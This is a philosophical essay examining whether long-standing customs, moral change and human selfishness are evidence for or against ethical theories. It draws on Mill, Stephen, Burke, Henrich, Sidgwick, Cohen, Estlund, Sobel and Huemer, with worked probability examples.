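Mill grants that the fact that a practice is widespread is sometimes strong evidence that it serves good ends, or once did. This is so when people adopted it, or kept it up, as a means to those ends and had learned from experience how best to achieve them. If societies had tried the rule of women over men, equality, and various mixtures of these, and had then chosen the rule of men because both sexes were happier under it, Mill would accept that choice as some evidence that it was the best arrangement at the time.

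He also makes a seemingly dangerous concession. He agrees to let custom and general feeling decide the case against him unless he can show that they arose from something other than their soundness and that they draw their strength from the worse parts of human nature. He compares this to proving that someone has tampered with the judge, and he thinks it is the easiest part of his task.

According to Mill, nobody ever compared men's rule over women with the alternatives. Men were stronger than women and wanted to possess them, so from the earliest times every woman was in bondage to some man. Lawmakers then turned this physical fact into a legal right. Later generations made the bondage milder but never asked whether it should exist.

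Much of this history is guesswork. Mill offers no evidence about the earliest societies, and he claims that nobody had ever tried another system, which he could not have known. He says that a bad origin leaves no presumption in the practice's favour. It would not show that the practice is bad, and he doesn't say that it would.

Mill's better argument does not depend on how male rule began. He compares it with other kinds of power that had recently ended or still existed. Slavery enriched a small part of the English population, and he says that everyone without a stake in it abhorred it. Yet Englishmen could legally own slaves less than forty years before he wrote. An absolute monarchy benefits one man and perhaps his heir, and humiliates everyone else, but it still existed or had only just ended in the great nations of Europe outside England. Male rule benefits every man, the farm labourer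 as much as the nobleman, and gives each man power over the people he lives with. Each woman lives under the eye of one of her masters and has no means of combining with other women against him. Mill concludes that male rule, if unjust, was bound to outlast every other form of unjust power.

Mill thus puts the chance of conflict if the theory is true close to one. The chance of conflict if the theory is false cannot be more than one, so the likelihood ratio cannot be far below one. The survival of male rule is therefore at most weak evidence against the theory. The argument also answers the appeal to the number of societies that have had male rule. Men are stronger than women everywhere, so societies that never met had the same cause for the same practice.

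### What can one infer from women's silence?

Some of Mill's opponents said women accepted male rule, so it did not rest on force. Mill replies that many did not accept it. Thousands had petitioned Parliament for the vote, and women in America, France, Italy, Switzerland and Russia were also protesting. He adds that men want willing favourites rather than forced slaves, so they have used the whole of education to make women submissive. He also says that a wife who complains of ill treatment risks more of it, and that people under an old power usually complain first of its abuse rather than of the power itself.

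He can consistently count protest as evidence of injustice and discount silence, because protest can be much stronger evidence than silence when protesting is difficult or risky. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a large petition has a 30% chance of appearing if women resent their position and a 5% chance if they are content. A petition then multiplies the odds that they resent it by six. If no petition appears, the odds are multiplied by 0.7/0.95, which reduces them by only about a quarter.

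Someone could still abuse this reasoning by treating every contented woman as a victim of her education, so that nothing women say in favour of the existing arrangement could count. Mill partly avoids this problem by proposing to remove the legal barriers and see what women choose. If they really prefer the domestic life that men assign to them, he says, no law is needed to keep them in it.

### Stephen's reply

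The lawyer James Fitzjames Stephen attacked Mill's book in a two-part review, *Mr. Mill on the Subjection of Women* (1869). Stephen was also a utilitarian of a kind. Liberty Fund's *Stephen's Critique of Mill's Idea of Liberty* (1993), the foreword to an edition of his later book against Mill, describes his utilitarianism as a preference for facts over abstract reasoning and for reforming practices over abolishing them. So he and Mill disagreed more about what we can learn from a law's survival than about what laws are for.

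Stephen first objects that Mill's test would discredit nearly every practice. He argues that no society has ever tried out different forms of organization to see which is best, and that political history is a series of struggles between people who each thought their own course the best. If a practice gets authority only from deliberate comparison, its long survival is hardly ever an argument for it.

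He is right that the test is strict, but Mill gives an example of a practice that meets it fairly well. European governments used to prescribe who could practise each trade and how, and makers who used new methods could end up in the pillory. Mill says governments gave this up only after almost every version of the policy had ended in disaster. People had lived under both systems and could compare the results, even though nobody had designed an experiment. Stephen answers that free choice is not always best, and points out that the law kept women out of coal pits and shut down gambling houses. These cases may show that Mill stated the principle too broadly, but they do not show that people learned nothing from trying both systems.

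Stephen's second objection is that all law is organized force. If an origin in force makes a law suspect, then parental authority, private property and most national borders are suspect too. This would be a serious problem for Mill if he had argued that force makes a law wrong. At this point he has argued only that it removes a reason for thinking the law right, and someone can accept that about property and still defend it by its effects. (Mill does go on to claim that the course of history counts against male rule, but he bases that on the direction of change rather than on force.)

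Mill says that male rule has such a strong hold on society that it would survive even if it were wrong. The most interesting objection comes from Stephen, who replies that relations with so strong a hold are probably adapted to human nature, and that the chance of changing human nature for the better is tiny. He adds that laws closely follow the distribution of power in the long run. Because men are stronger, he argues, a law that treats husband and wife as equals will not make them equal, and men's strength will take effect in some harsher way. He also argues that equal partners must be free to part, and imagines a man of thirty-three who leaves a wife of the same age with four children under eight. The man can start again, but she can neither remarry easily nor take up a profession.

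If laws follow power, as Stephen says, then a law that favours the strong will last whether or not it is just. Stephen's best point against reform therefore weakens the argument from custom, because it supports Mill's view that the law's survival is poor evidence in its favour. The remaining argument against reform is a prediction that equality would leave women worse off. A utilitarian should take that seriously, but it needs support from evidence about how women fare under different laws. Mill remarked in 1869 that experience could not decide between two courses when people had tried only one. Many countries have since made husbands and wives equal in law, so people no longer have to infer the effects from how long the old arrangement lasted.

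### Burke on the wisdom of many people

Stephen was right that Mill's test asks for a kind of deliberation that most societies never engage in. Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century politician who attacked the French Revolution, had already suggested another reason a custom might be a good guide. He thought each person's "private stock of reason" was small, and that people do better to draw on what nations have built up over many generations. He also thought that the science of government needs more experience than anyone can gain in a lifetime, and that sensible people should look for the "latent wisdom" in a common prejudice before they throw it out.

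In *Due Process Traditionalism*, Sunstein (2008) considers Burke's argument because American judges have used tradition to decide which rights the Constitution protects. He suggests that the best way to understand the argument is through Condorcet's theorem. If millions of people have accepted a custom, and each was a little more likely to be right than wrong, their agreement is strong evidence for it.

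It is often unclear what the people who followed an established practice agreed about. A society may have kept capital punishment for centuries because people thought it deterred murderers, or because they thought murderers deserved to die. A theorist who denies that anyone deserves to die contradicts the second group but not necessarily the first, so we cannot tell from the age of the practice how many people have rejected that view. They may also have shared a bias or had no say. Sunstein calls it implausible to defend slavery on the ground that many people lived in accordance with it.

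The case for taking Burke's advice also gets weaker as more people take it. Adrian Vermeule, another legal scholar, points out that people who follow a tradition because they trust the wisdom of earlier generations add no judgement of their own. After a thousand years of such deference, the tradition might contain only the first generation's judgement, just as the ten societies had all copied one ancestor.

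Traditionalists can reply that people do not copy customs blindly, and would drop one that was obviously silly or harmful. If that is true, each generation that keeps a custom adds a little evidence in its favor. Sunstein accepts that beliefs held only because others hold them tend to collapse once contrary information appears. But he notes that fear for their reputation may lead people to keep up a practice they privately dislike, and that they may never get a clear sign that it does harm. Both conditions are common in moral matters.

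Sunstein does think that some traditions pass. His example is the prohibition of suicide. No group imposed it on another, and he thinks that no bias explains it and that many people have independently supported it. Even this example is doubtful. Singer attributes common views about suicide to centuries of Christian teaching, and if he is right, far fewer people reached their views independently than Sunstein supposes.

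### Customs that work though nobody knows why

In a 1983 lecture, the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek defended tradition without assuming that anyone had judged well. He argued that rules about the family, property and promises spread because groups that followed them grew faster than others. The members did not have to understand the rules or even like them. He concluded that reason can improve a moral tradition from within, by making its parts produce their effects more consistently, but cannot replace it.

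In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how European explorers starved in places where local people lived well. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* takes this as evidence against the popular view that humans succeeded through raw intelligence. The explorers were presumably no less intelligent than the locals, but they lacked techniques that the locals had inherited.

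Henrich's best-known case is manioc, a staple root for many people in the Amazon. The bitter varieties grow well even in poor soil, partly because they contain compounds that release cyanide and so keep insects off. In his account, given in the University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?*, badly prepared manioc can taste fine and still poison people over years, causing goitre, paralysis of the legs and damage to the nervous system. Yet societies in the Americas that have relied on bitter manioc for thousands of years show no sign of chronic poisoning. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon process it over several days, and the later steps remove cyanide that nobody can taste. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organization, people there regard the procedure as what they have always done, and Henrich concludes that the culture is "smarter than the people in it".

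A clever Tukanoan who demanded a reason for every step might do serious harm. Boiling removes the bitterness, so she could reasonably suppose that the extra days of waiting were unnecessary, and years might pass before anyone fell ill. This possibility is a real objection to theorists who treat a custom as pointless because nobody can say what it is for.

Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* challenges part of the story. People do inherit useful techniques that would be hard for one person to invent, but it is less clear that they follow the last steps on faith. As the title suggests, they may prefer the taste. If so, they had an ordinary reason for waiting, and the case gives less support to the idea that people should obey customs they cannot explain.

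The slowness of the poison is also a problem for the traditionalist. If people can't notice for many years that dropping a good custom harms them, they may also fail to notice the harm of keeping a bad one. We know the Tukanoans' procedure works because chemists can measure cyanide before and after it. A custom becomes a famous example only once someone has found out what it does for people. To know how far to trust unexplained customs in general, we would need a sample that included useless and harmful ones.

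### Is what helps a group survive therefore right?

Even if Hayek is right that groups with certain rules outgrew the rest, Sunstein says, concluding that the rules are good requires a mechanism that favours good rules and a standard for calling them good. Biologists have both when they explain why animals are well adapted, because natural selection favours reproductive success, which is also how they measure adaptation. In morality, nobody has shown that competition between customs favours the right ones. If it favoured efficient customs, someone would still have to argue that efficiency makes them right.

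Often a wrong custom would help a group grow just as well as a right one. A group that drives its neighbours off their land and enslaves the prisoners may grow faster than a peaceful one, and its victims' suffering doesn't slow its growth, because they are outsiders. A rule can also harm some members of a group while making the whole group larger. Mill imagines an opponent who says that society needs women to marry and have children, that they won't do so unless compelled, and that men must therefore compel them. Stephen protests that nobody ever said anything so foolish. But even if the premises were true, and societies that compelled women outgrew those that didn't, it would not follow that the compulsion was right. Compulsion would be about as likely to succeed whether it was right or wrong.

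A rule's survival matters more when the people who follow it are also the ones who gain or lose by it. Everyone who eats manioc benefits from the waiting, which takes a couple of days. Almost any moral theory gives some weight to people's health, so preventing poisoning is a good reason to keep the procedure. CIFAR also discusses the norm of monogamous marriage, which most people in Western societies accept although few can explain it. That norm may well have useful effects too, but it restricts people who would rather live differently. One has to decide how much their losses count before calling the norm good on balance, and its age does not help with that decision.

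Hayek and Henrich have a stronger case against derived norms than against basic principles. A derived norm depends on facts about what happens when people follow it, and a custom that has lasted may be better evidence about those facts than a theorist's guess. Someone who thinks people should do whatever makes everyone best off might infer that they should abolish private property or break promises that have become inconvenient. If societies that kept property and promises flourished and others failed, she would have good reason to think her inference was wrong. She would have much less reason to give up the principle, since she would be using it to explain why the failures were bad. A utilitarian who told the Tukanoans to stop spending so much time processing their manioc would also be giving bad advice, but her mistake would be factual, since the processing removes cyanide.

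## Do changes in human nature and circumstances explain the conflict away?

A utilitarian who gives the Tukanoans bad advice about manioc can withdraw the advice and keep her principle. Defenders of unpopular theories often go further. They argue that conflict with today's institutions tells us very little about a theory's basic principles, because the institutions belong to one time and place:

1. Derived norms depend on facts about people and their situation.
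2. Those facts change.
3. People fitted their present institutions to present facts, or to past ones.
4. So a conflict between these institutions and a theory says little about the theory's basic principles.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is true of some institutions, but others probably only ever suited the interests of those in charge. The main problem is the conclusion, because a basic principle combined with today's facts also yields norms for today.

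### Lending at interest

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, compares the moral codes of different ages and countries. He finds that they differ largely where actions have different effects, or where people foresee or care about different effects. He takes some examples from the Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart. According to Stewart, South Sea Islanders treated theft as a minor offence because they could live with little or no labour, and people without a proper system of criminal justice excused private killing. Stewart also says that societies with little commerce usually condemn lending at interest, because there the lender profits from his neighbours' hardship.

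For example, suppose a village farmer harvests 20 sacks of grain in a normal year, and his family needs 18. After a bad harvest he borrows 5 sacks to keep them alive. If his neighbour charges no interest, he can repay the loan from three normal harvests. At 40% a year the interest is 2 sacks, which is his whole surplus, so he can pay it every year for the rest of his life and still owe 5 sacks. At 50% the debt grows every year until he loses his land. If the neighbour had kept the grain, he might have lost some of it to rats.

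Now suppose a baker borrows £10,000 at 8% for an oven that adds £3,000 a year to her income. If she puts all the extra income towards the debt, she clears it in a little over four years and has the oven. The lender could have invested the money elsewhere and would not have lent it without interest, so a ban on interest would leave both of them worse off.

Someone who thinks people should follow whatever rules make everyone best off on the whole would therefore forbid interest in the village and allow it in the baker's town. The villagers and the townspeople could share every basic ethical principle, even though a traveller who knew only the two rules might think they disagreed about ethics. Some people in the town may also be in the farmer's position, such as a man who borrows at a very high rate to buy food before payday, and the principle might support a special rule for them. Sidgwick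 similarly says that common-sense morality suits only ordinary people in ordinary circumstances.

The example does not show that the principle is true. Someone who cares nothing for the total, and simply thinks that one must not profit from another person's desperation, would arrive at much the same two rules. The example also does not show how the villagers arrived at their rules. Sidgwick doubts that people usually worked out their moral rules from the consequences. He notes that Aristotle confined courage to the dangers of war. We can explain this by how much a Greek's happiness depended on the survival of his city, but this explanation never occurred to Aristotle.

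### Can one write a code for all ages?

If the right rules vary this much, a theorist might try to describe the rules for an ideal society and treat existing ones as temporary, as the English philosopher Herbert Spencer did. He believed that humanity was evolving towards a perfect society, in which people's voluntary actions would give pleasure to everyone they affected and pain to nobody. In *The Data of Ethics* he calls the rules of that society "absolute ethics" and the closest approximation that imperfect people can manage "relative ethics". His earlier *Social Statics* said that moral philosophy deals only with the "straight man", and that a problem with a crooked man in it has no solution. If that were right, present institutions could hardly be evidence about ethics, since crooked people made them for other crooked people.

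Sidgwick replies that nobody can foresee what these perfect people would be like clearly enough even to outline their code, and that the code would be of little use to us if we had it. A society without punishment, for instance, would differ so much from ours that copying its rules closely would be pointless. The quickest way to reach such a society might even start with changes that make ours less like it.

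Liberty Matters' *Some Implications of Spencer’s Relative Ethics* (2014), written from a libertarian point of view, objects to passages in which Spencer lets a society's self-preservation override the claims of individuals. This is a large concession for Spencer, who is famous for defending individual liberty. A theorist who keeps his ideals for a perfect society can end up accepting almost anything until that society exists.

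Sidgwick is nearly as critical of the idea of an ideal utilitarian code. People's intellects, feelings and circumstances vary so much that it seems absurd to him, at least at first sight, to lay down one set of rules for mankind. A utilitarian could write rules for "an average Englishman" instead, but the average Englishman already has a morality. If she keeps it, she is no longer writing a code from scratch, but without it she is writing for someone so hypothetical that the code has no clear practical purpose. She also can't assume that human nature will stay the same in the distant future, because people's knowledge, sympathies and impulses keep changing.

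Sidgwick concludes that a reformer has to take people's existing moral habits into account. An existing rule may not be the best rule for people as they are, but it may still be the best one she can get them to obey. If she attacks it, she may only weaken an old habit without replacing it.

The norms derived from a principle depend partly on people's present morality, so a radical principle may support fairly conservative advice for now. This reduces some conflicts between theory and practice in a way that the argument from changing norms leaves out. But Sidgwick doesn't think the conflict disappears. He notes that when circumstances change quickly, feelings that used to be useful can survive and do harm. He also thinks that other ages' moral codes had obvious faults, and that ours probably has similar ones that we miss because they are familiar. He therefore says utilitarians have a duty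 to revise common-sense morality thoroughly, rule by rule.

### Why basic principles might not depend on facts

The argument also assumes that basic principles stay the same while the facts change. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2003) defends this assumption in *Facts and principles* against John Rawls, who thought that even the first principles of justice depend on the facts of human life. Mandle (2009), in *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)*, sets out this defence as it appears in Cohen's later book.

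The fact that interest ruins borrowers supports the village rule against it, and there must be some explanation why. Cohen claims that any such explanation involves a more basic principle, perhaps that one should not enrich oneself by ruining one's neighbours. A villager could accept that principle even if interest ruined nobody. If the principle itself depends on some further fact, such as that ruined people suffer, we can ask why that fact matters, and so on. Cohen thinks this has to stop somewhere, because few people believe in an infinite number of principles, and someone whose reasons never came to an end would not clearly grasp what she believes and why. He concludes that every principle that depends on facts ultimately depends on one that doesn't.

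A principle of this kind can still mention facts. Thomas Pogge distinguishes facts that appear in a principle's content from facts that must hold for the principle to apply. "Relieve pain where you can" mentions pain, but one could accept it in a world where nobody was in pain.

Some critics reject Cohen's picture altogether. *Rescuing Political Theory From Fact-Insensitivity* presents moral principles as parts of a web of beliefs that includes factual ones. On this view, the fundamental principles are just those most deeply embedded in the web, and they depend on facts as all the others do. *How Insensitive* raises a narrower problem. One can turn any rule into a principle that doesn't depend on the facts by writing the facts into it, as in "if interest ruins borrowers, do not charge it". But this only restates that the fact supports the rule, which explains nothing. It would also make a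 theory too easy to protect, since anyone could defend a list of unrelated customs by adding an "if" to each one and calling the result a set of basic principles.

Even if Cohen is right that basic principles don't depend on facts, what people think or do could still be evidence about them. Mandle worries that Cohen leaves basic principles with no justification unless they justify themselves, and no room for reflective equilibrium. In the discussion below Mandle's post, the philosopher Tom Hurka replies that Cohen's argument concerns what makes a principle true, not how we find out that it is. Gravity explains why a ball falls, but we learn about gravity by watching things fall. In the same way, people's judgements could be evidence for a principle without making it true. Ronzoni and Valentini (2008), in *On the meta-ethical status of constructivism*, similarly take Cohen's thesis to be about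 the logical structure of principles, not how to justify them.

It is also hard to be certain about basic principles in unfamiliar conditions. Cohen finds it "bewildering" to say which principles we would accept for beings who were like human adults except that they lived for only twenty-four hours. Mandle points out that our most secure moral judgements are about beings like us in circumstances like ours. If so, most of the evidence about a supposedly universal principle has to come from conditions we know, and someone who dismisses every conflict under present conditions discards most of that evidence.

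### When is the argument a good one?

Suppose a theory's basic principle, combined with present facts, implies that we should abolish some institution, but informed people with nothing at stake think about it calmly and disagree. People may live quite differently in two hundred years, but that doesn't explain the conflict away, because both the theory's implication and these people's judgement are about the present.

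The reply is better if the institution hasn't kept up with changes in circumstances. A town might still ban interest long after most of its borrowers are bakers rather than starving farmers, and that ban would be weak evidence against a theory that permits interest. The reply also works if the theory describes what people should do under conditions that don't yet exist. For example, Spencer describes a perfect society without prisons, which doesn't imply that we should open our prisons now.

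How far the argument protects a principle depends on how confident one is that the disputed norm follows from it. Suppose someone thinks a principle is 50% likely to be true. She then learns that most informed, disinterested people reject a norm she had derived from it. She thinks there was a 20% chance of this if the norm is correct and 80% if it is not. For simplicity, she also assumes that the norm is incorrect if the principle is false.

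| Her confidence that the norm follows, given present facts | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the principle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.29 | about 22% |
| 50% | 0.63 | about 38% |
| 10% | 0.93 | about 48% |

In the middle row, there was an even chance that the norm follows from the principle. If the principle is true, the chance of the conflict was therefore 50%, halfway between 20% and 80%. Dividing 50% by 80% gives a ratio of about 0.63.

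The conflict in the bottom row barely affects her confidence in the principle because she has very little idea whether the principle supports the norm at all. A principle this well protected gives little guidance. *Facts, principles, and (real) politics* (2016) argues that political theorists face a similar choice between principles that do not depend on our present understanding of human motivation and principles that reliably produce political judgements.

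So the argument doesn't make a theory immune to every test. It would if the theory's defender could be sure of a derivation whenever people liked the result, and unsure whenever they didn't. Sidgwick runs some risk of this. He argues that moral codes tend to vary with the effects of actions, and counts this in favour of utilitarianism. When a code doesn't fit, he suggests that it exaggerates a useful feeling, extends one by a false analogy, or preserves one that is no longer useful. Given these explanations, it is hard to think of a custom that he would have to count against utilitarianism.

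He does partly guard against this by naming general causes of error. Ordinary people have had narrow sympathies and have often misunderstood what causes what. They have also wanted to please their superiors, and some religious teachers have passed on their own unusual sensibilities to their followers. One can look for these influences behind a custom without first asking whether a utilitarian would approve of it. If a custom conflicts with utilitarianism and none of these influences seems to be present, the conflict should count for more.

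Appealing to changing facts doesn't answer an example that stipulates the facts. A utilitarian can't, for instance, answer the case of the surgeon and the five patients by saying that conditions may change.

### What people cannot bring themselves to do

Critics of demanding theories often say that human nature is one fact that won't change. They usually appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do what they can't do. By this principle, a theory is false if people are too selfish to live as it requires.

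Estlund (2011), in *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, accepts the principle for the sake of argument but denies that it has this consequence. He says a person can do something when she would tend to succeed if she tried and didn't give up. On this account, someone who will never help his neighbour because he doesn't care about her can still help her. Estlund says the same of people who cannot bring themselves to try.

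Estlund gives the example of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the side of the road. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, and he wishes he had more willpower, but he is so selfish that he can't make himself take the rubbish to the dump. Hardly anyone would say that Bill therefore has no duty to stop. Estlund then imagines other people queuing up behind Bill to make the same excuse. If the excuse fails for Bill, it fails for each of them, even if the queue contains the whole human race. Otherwise, if cruelty turned out to be part of human nature, people would have no duty not to be cruel.

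Estlund applies this to a scheme that the political theorist Joseph Carens devised. In Carens's market, people earn different incomes, but the state taxes and redistributes income so that everyone ends up with the same amount. Everyone nevertheless works as productively as if they could keep what they earned. If people would never work this way, it would be a mistake to set up the market, and Estlund agrees that any institutional proposal has to take account of how people will behave. But he thinks it could still be true that a just society would set up the market and comply with it.

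He compares this with a professor who is asked to review a book for a journal but always puts things off. The professor ought to accept the assignment and write the review, but if he is not going to write it, perhaps he ought not to accept. So a theory can imply both that a society is at fault for lacking a market like Carens's and that it should not introduce one. *Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund, 2020) makes the general claim that a theory of justice may be true even if no society is ever likely to meet its standard.

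Estlund also separates having an excuse from having no duty. Suppose someone could save several people by walking across a glass bridge high above a canyon, but she is too afraid. Perhaps we should not blame her, but her fear does not make it right to leave them to die. Her excuse would fail if she could make herself cross for a cat, or if she could do it only for people of her own race.

Several philosophers think Estlund goes too far. *Motivational limitations on the demands of justice* uses Estlund's own account of ability to argue that when a person makes a good-faith effort to overcome her lack of motivation, her limits can affect what justice demands. It also argues that justice in general depends on what people are sufficiently likely to be motivated to do. Nicholas Southwood rejects Estlund's argument too, but he thinks its failure points to another way of resisting the appeal to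 human nature.

People who try in good faith and still fail do seem to be a problem for Estlund. Suppose Bill asks his friends to check on him, takes a course in self-control, and still ends up at the roadside every week. On Estlund's definition he can stop, because he would succeed if he didn't give up. This is a generous notion of ability if Bill can't avoid giving up. But such cases do little to help someone who appeals to ordinary human selfishness, because most people who give nothing to famine relief have not tried hard to become more generous and failed.

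Estlund's argument also depends on moral opinion more than it may seem to. We reject Bill's plea because we already think such selfishness is a fault. Estlund does not think it is always wrong for people to favour themselves or their families. Plato wanted parents to give up their children to be raised in common, and many parents could not do it. On Estlund's view, this inability does not refute Plato, but a judgement that parents may reasonably keep their children might. The argument rests on a considered judgement about whether a motive is good, not on whether it is common or natural.

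### Can a theory ask too much?

Many people make a judgement of this kind about consequentialism, the theory that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. Almost any spare money or time would do more good for someone else, so the theory leaves little room for a person's own projects. According to the demandingness objection, this is more than can reasonably be required of people, so they have no duty to comply even if they are able to.

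Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, says that most philosophers take the objection for granted. He thinks they need to explain why there are limits on what morality can demand, and that an intuition that such limits exist is not enough. The explanation is hard to give because ordinary morality lies between two extremes. People may make large sacrifices or refuse to, but they must help others when helping requires almost no sacrifice.

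Kagan finds that the arguments he considers tend to fail at one of these points. David Heyd, who wrote a book on acts that go beyond duty, suggests that we cannot compare the strength of our reasons to help others with that of our reasons to pursue our own ends. That would explain why large sacrifices are optional, but it would make trivial ones optional too. Heyd also says that morality exists only to secure the minimum conditions of social life. But nearly everyone thinks we have a duty to save a stranger's life when we can do so without sacrifice, and society would survive if nobody ever did. Thomas Nagel thinks that a person's ambition to become a first-rate pianist gives her a reason to practise but gives other people little or no reason to want her to. If her reason outweighs the good she could do for others, she may practise. But then it is hard to see why she may also give up the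 piano to help them, since she would be acting against the stronger reason.

In *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel thinks that the objection can't be fundamental even if the intuition behind it is correct. In his example, Sally will die unless she gets one of Joe's two healthy kidneys, and Joe's life with one kidney would be worse but still decent. Consequentialism requires Joe to give up a kidney, and people object that this is too much to require of him. Sobel points out that if a morality lets Joe refuse, Sally dies, which is a greater loss than a kidney. If only the size of the loss mattered, that morality would be the more demanding one. We find consequentialism more demanding because we already think that the losses a theory requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows people to suffer when nobody helps them. Consequentialists reject this distinction,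 so the objection assumes what it was supposed to show.

Kagan and Liam Murphy had made a related point about harm. Morality forbids a man to kill his rich uncle for the inheritance, however much the money would improve his life, and nobody calls that too demanding. Samuel Scheffler proposed to make consequentialism less demanding by letting people give extra weight to their own interests. If a person may count his own interests ten times over, he may refuse to give up 1 unit of well-being to bring a stranger 9. But the same weighting lets him impose a loss of 9 on the stranger to gain 1 for himself, which ordinary morality forbids. Something other than the size of his sacrifice must explain why ordinary morality lets him refuse the help but not impose the loss.

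A defender of the objection could say that it concerns sacrifices over a whole life. Any plausible morality demands sacrifices occasionally, but consequentialism would demand them nearly every day. Sobel replies that this still counts only what the helper loses. If everyone complied with consequentialism, people would on average be at least as well off as under any rival theory. People who complain about the sacrifices often also complain that consequentialism makes us as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we actively do, and *Responsibility and the Demands of Morality* (2015) suggests that this second complaint may be what really bothers them. In *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, Sobel later says that anyone who presses the objection must explain which losses count as especially demanding.

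If Sobel is right, a critic should not count "most people think that Joe may keep his kidney" and "consequentialism is too demanding" as separate evidence against consequentialism, because they are largely the same judgement. But Sobel has not shown that this judgement is worthless as evidence. If nearly everyone who considers Joe's case carefully thinks that he may refuse, that is some evidence that the distinction between requiring a loss and allowing one matters, even if no one can explain why.

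Others do attack the judgement. Braddock (2013) argues in *Defusing the demandingness objection* that the causes of our intuitions about demandingness are unreliable. Tedesco (2011) appeals to neuroscience to argue that moral intuitions are basically emotional responses and so should have only a modest role. That evidence is open to the doubts about Greene's experiments and about whether emotion distorts moral judgement. A simpler reason for caution is that anyone with money to spare has a personal stake in how much the rich must give. Joe's case is better evidence in this respect, because few of us expect a stranger to need our kidney. It would be better still to ask people who might equally well have been Joe or Sally.

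### Teaching a more demanding code

Human selfishness might also limit our duties because it is hard to teach people to be less selfish. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker defends a form of rule-consequentialism on which an act is wrong if it breaks the code that would have the best expected results if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it. Those results include the burdens of getting people to accept the code. Teaching a code that required enormous sacrifices would take a great deal of time, effort and guilt, so Hooker expects the best code to be more moderate.

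This resembles Sidgwick's point that the best rule may be the best of those people will obey, but Hooker asks about children who have not yet learned any morality. The difficulty of talking today's adults out of their prejudices therefore doesn't count in favour of those prejudices. Sidgwick would probably object that a world of such children is too hypothetical to guide what we do now, when parents and teachers already have a moral code.

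The best code on this view depends on how easily people learn to be generous. Suppose we are choosing between three rules about how much of their income well-off people must give away, with invented figures for the good each rule does and the effort needed to teach it.

| Required gift | Good done | Cost of teaching | Net benefit | Net benefit if teaching cost half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
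| 1% | 10 | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| 10% | 60 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 30% | 90 | 70 | 20 | 55 |

Suppose that, given how hard it is to teach generosity now, the best rule is to give 10%. If better schools or gentler parents made generosity half as hard to teach, the best rule would be to give 30%. Giving only 10% would then be wrong, even though the basic principle had not changed. So if human motivation can change, a critic who finds the 30% rule too demanding may be right about people now without having found a permanent limit on what morality can require.

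Sidgwick says that the range of people's sympathies and the strength of their impulses are always changing, partly under our control, and that some of these changes could make people much happier. Carens thinks that a suitable upbringing might produce people who would work hard for an equal income. If they are right, a theory's defender has to say both whether we should try to bring about such a change and what we should do without it. She may also have to rule out some methods. Estlund remarks that imprisoning and "re-educating" bigots would be wrong even if it worked, and that a society full of bigotry would still be unjust.

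The contentment of people brought up under a new code does not prove that the code is right, though. Parents can teach children to be comfortable with many things, including their own subordination, as Mill said of women's education. Supporters of almost any code could make it seem undemanding if they had enough control over how people grow up. If people raised to give away 30% of their income are happy to do it, the rule has become easy for them to follow. Whether they are right to think it a duty depends on whether their upbringing made them better judges of the question or merely more obedient, which their willingness to give does not show.

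## Is moral change evidence of moral progress?

A generation brought up to be generous may be no better than its parents at judging what people owe each other. The same doubt applies to slower changes, such as the abolition of slavery, which many countries allowed in 1800 and none allows today. If people changed their minds because they learned something about right and wrong, present moral opinion is better evidence than the opinion of 1800, and conflict with it counts more heavily against a theory. The date of an opinion matters much less if they changed their minds for some unrelated reason.

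People who speak of moral progress often conflate three claims: that values have moved in a steady direction, that they have improved, and, most ambitiously, that they changed because people came to recognise moral truths. A devout Catholic may agree that people have steadily given up fasting but deny that this is an improvement. An economic historian may consider the end of slavery an improvement but attribute it more to factories than to moral insight.

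### The liberal trend

Huemer (2016), in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, makes all three claims. He thinks humanity has been moving towards liberalism for millennia, and faster in the last two centuries. By liberalism he means a broad outlook rather than a political programme. It holds that people are moral equals, that each individual deserves respect, and that gratuitous coercion and violence are wrong. Nearly every moral philosopher now accepts this outlook, but Huemer thinks most societies in history did not.

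In Europe, the murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. In small societies without a state, killings account for an estimated 10% to 30% of deaths. Medieval authorities executed people for stealing cabbages or picking up sticks on the Sabbath, and they tortured suspected witches until they named others. Over the last four hundred years, Europe and most of the world abolished torture, at least in law. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by 2011. Women began to win the vote in large numbers around 1920.

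Most of this evidence concerns behaviour and institutions. Huemer's argument is about what people think is right, and for that he relies on examples. Aristotle described capturing slaves as a kind of hunting or war. In 1804 the American vice president, Aaron Burr, killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over some disparaging remarks. Such a duel would end any politician's career today. Nineteenth-century writers praised war for making men strong.

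The murder figures may be weak evidence about values. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, notes that the American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, although nobody supposes that Americans disapprove of murder more than they did then. He attributes the fall mainly to better policing. He also cites a study of skeletons from the Americas before Columbus, in which 2.7% of those from the Inca, Aztec and Maya states showed signs of violent injury, compared with 13.4% of those of hunter-gatherers, even though the Aztec empire was not liberal.

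Cofnas also doubts that the trend goes back as far as Huemer says. In every nomadic foraging society that anthropologists have observed, a grown man may not give orders to another, and hunters must share their meat. If our distant ancestors lived like this, steep hierarchies came only after people settled and began to farm, and the recent growth of equality is partly a return to something older. But these societies were far from liberal towards their neighbours. In twentieth-century studies, warfare accounted for 8% of male deaths among the Gebusi of Papua New Guinea and 59% among the Jivaro of South America.

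Even now people are much less liberal towards foreigners than towards fellow citizens. The American government spends under 1% of its budget on foreign aid, and in a 2017 survey of likely voters 57% said this was too much and 6% said it was too little. (The trend has therefore gone least far on the question where Singer's theory conflicts most with practice.)

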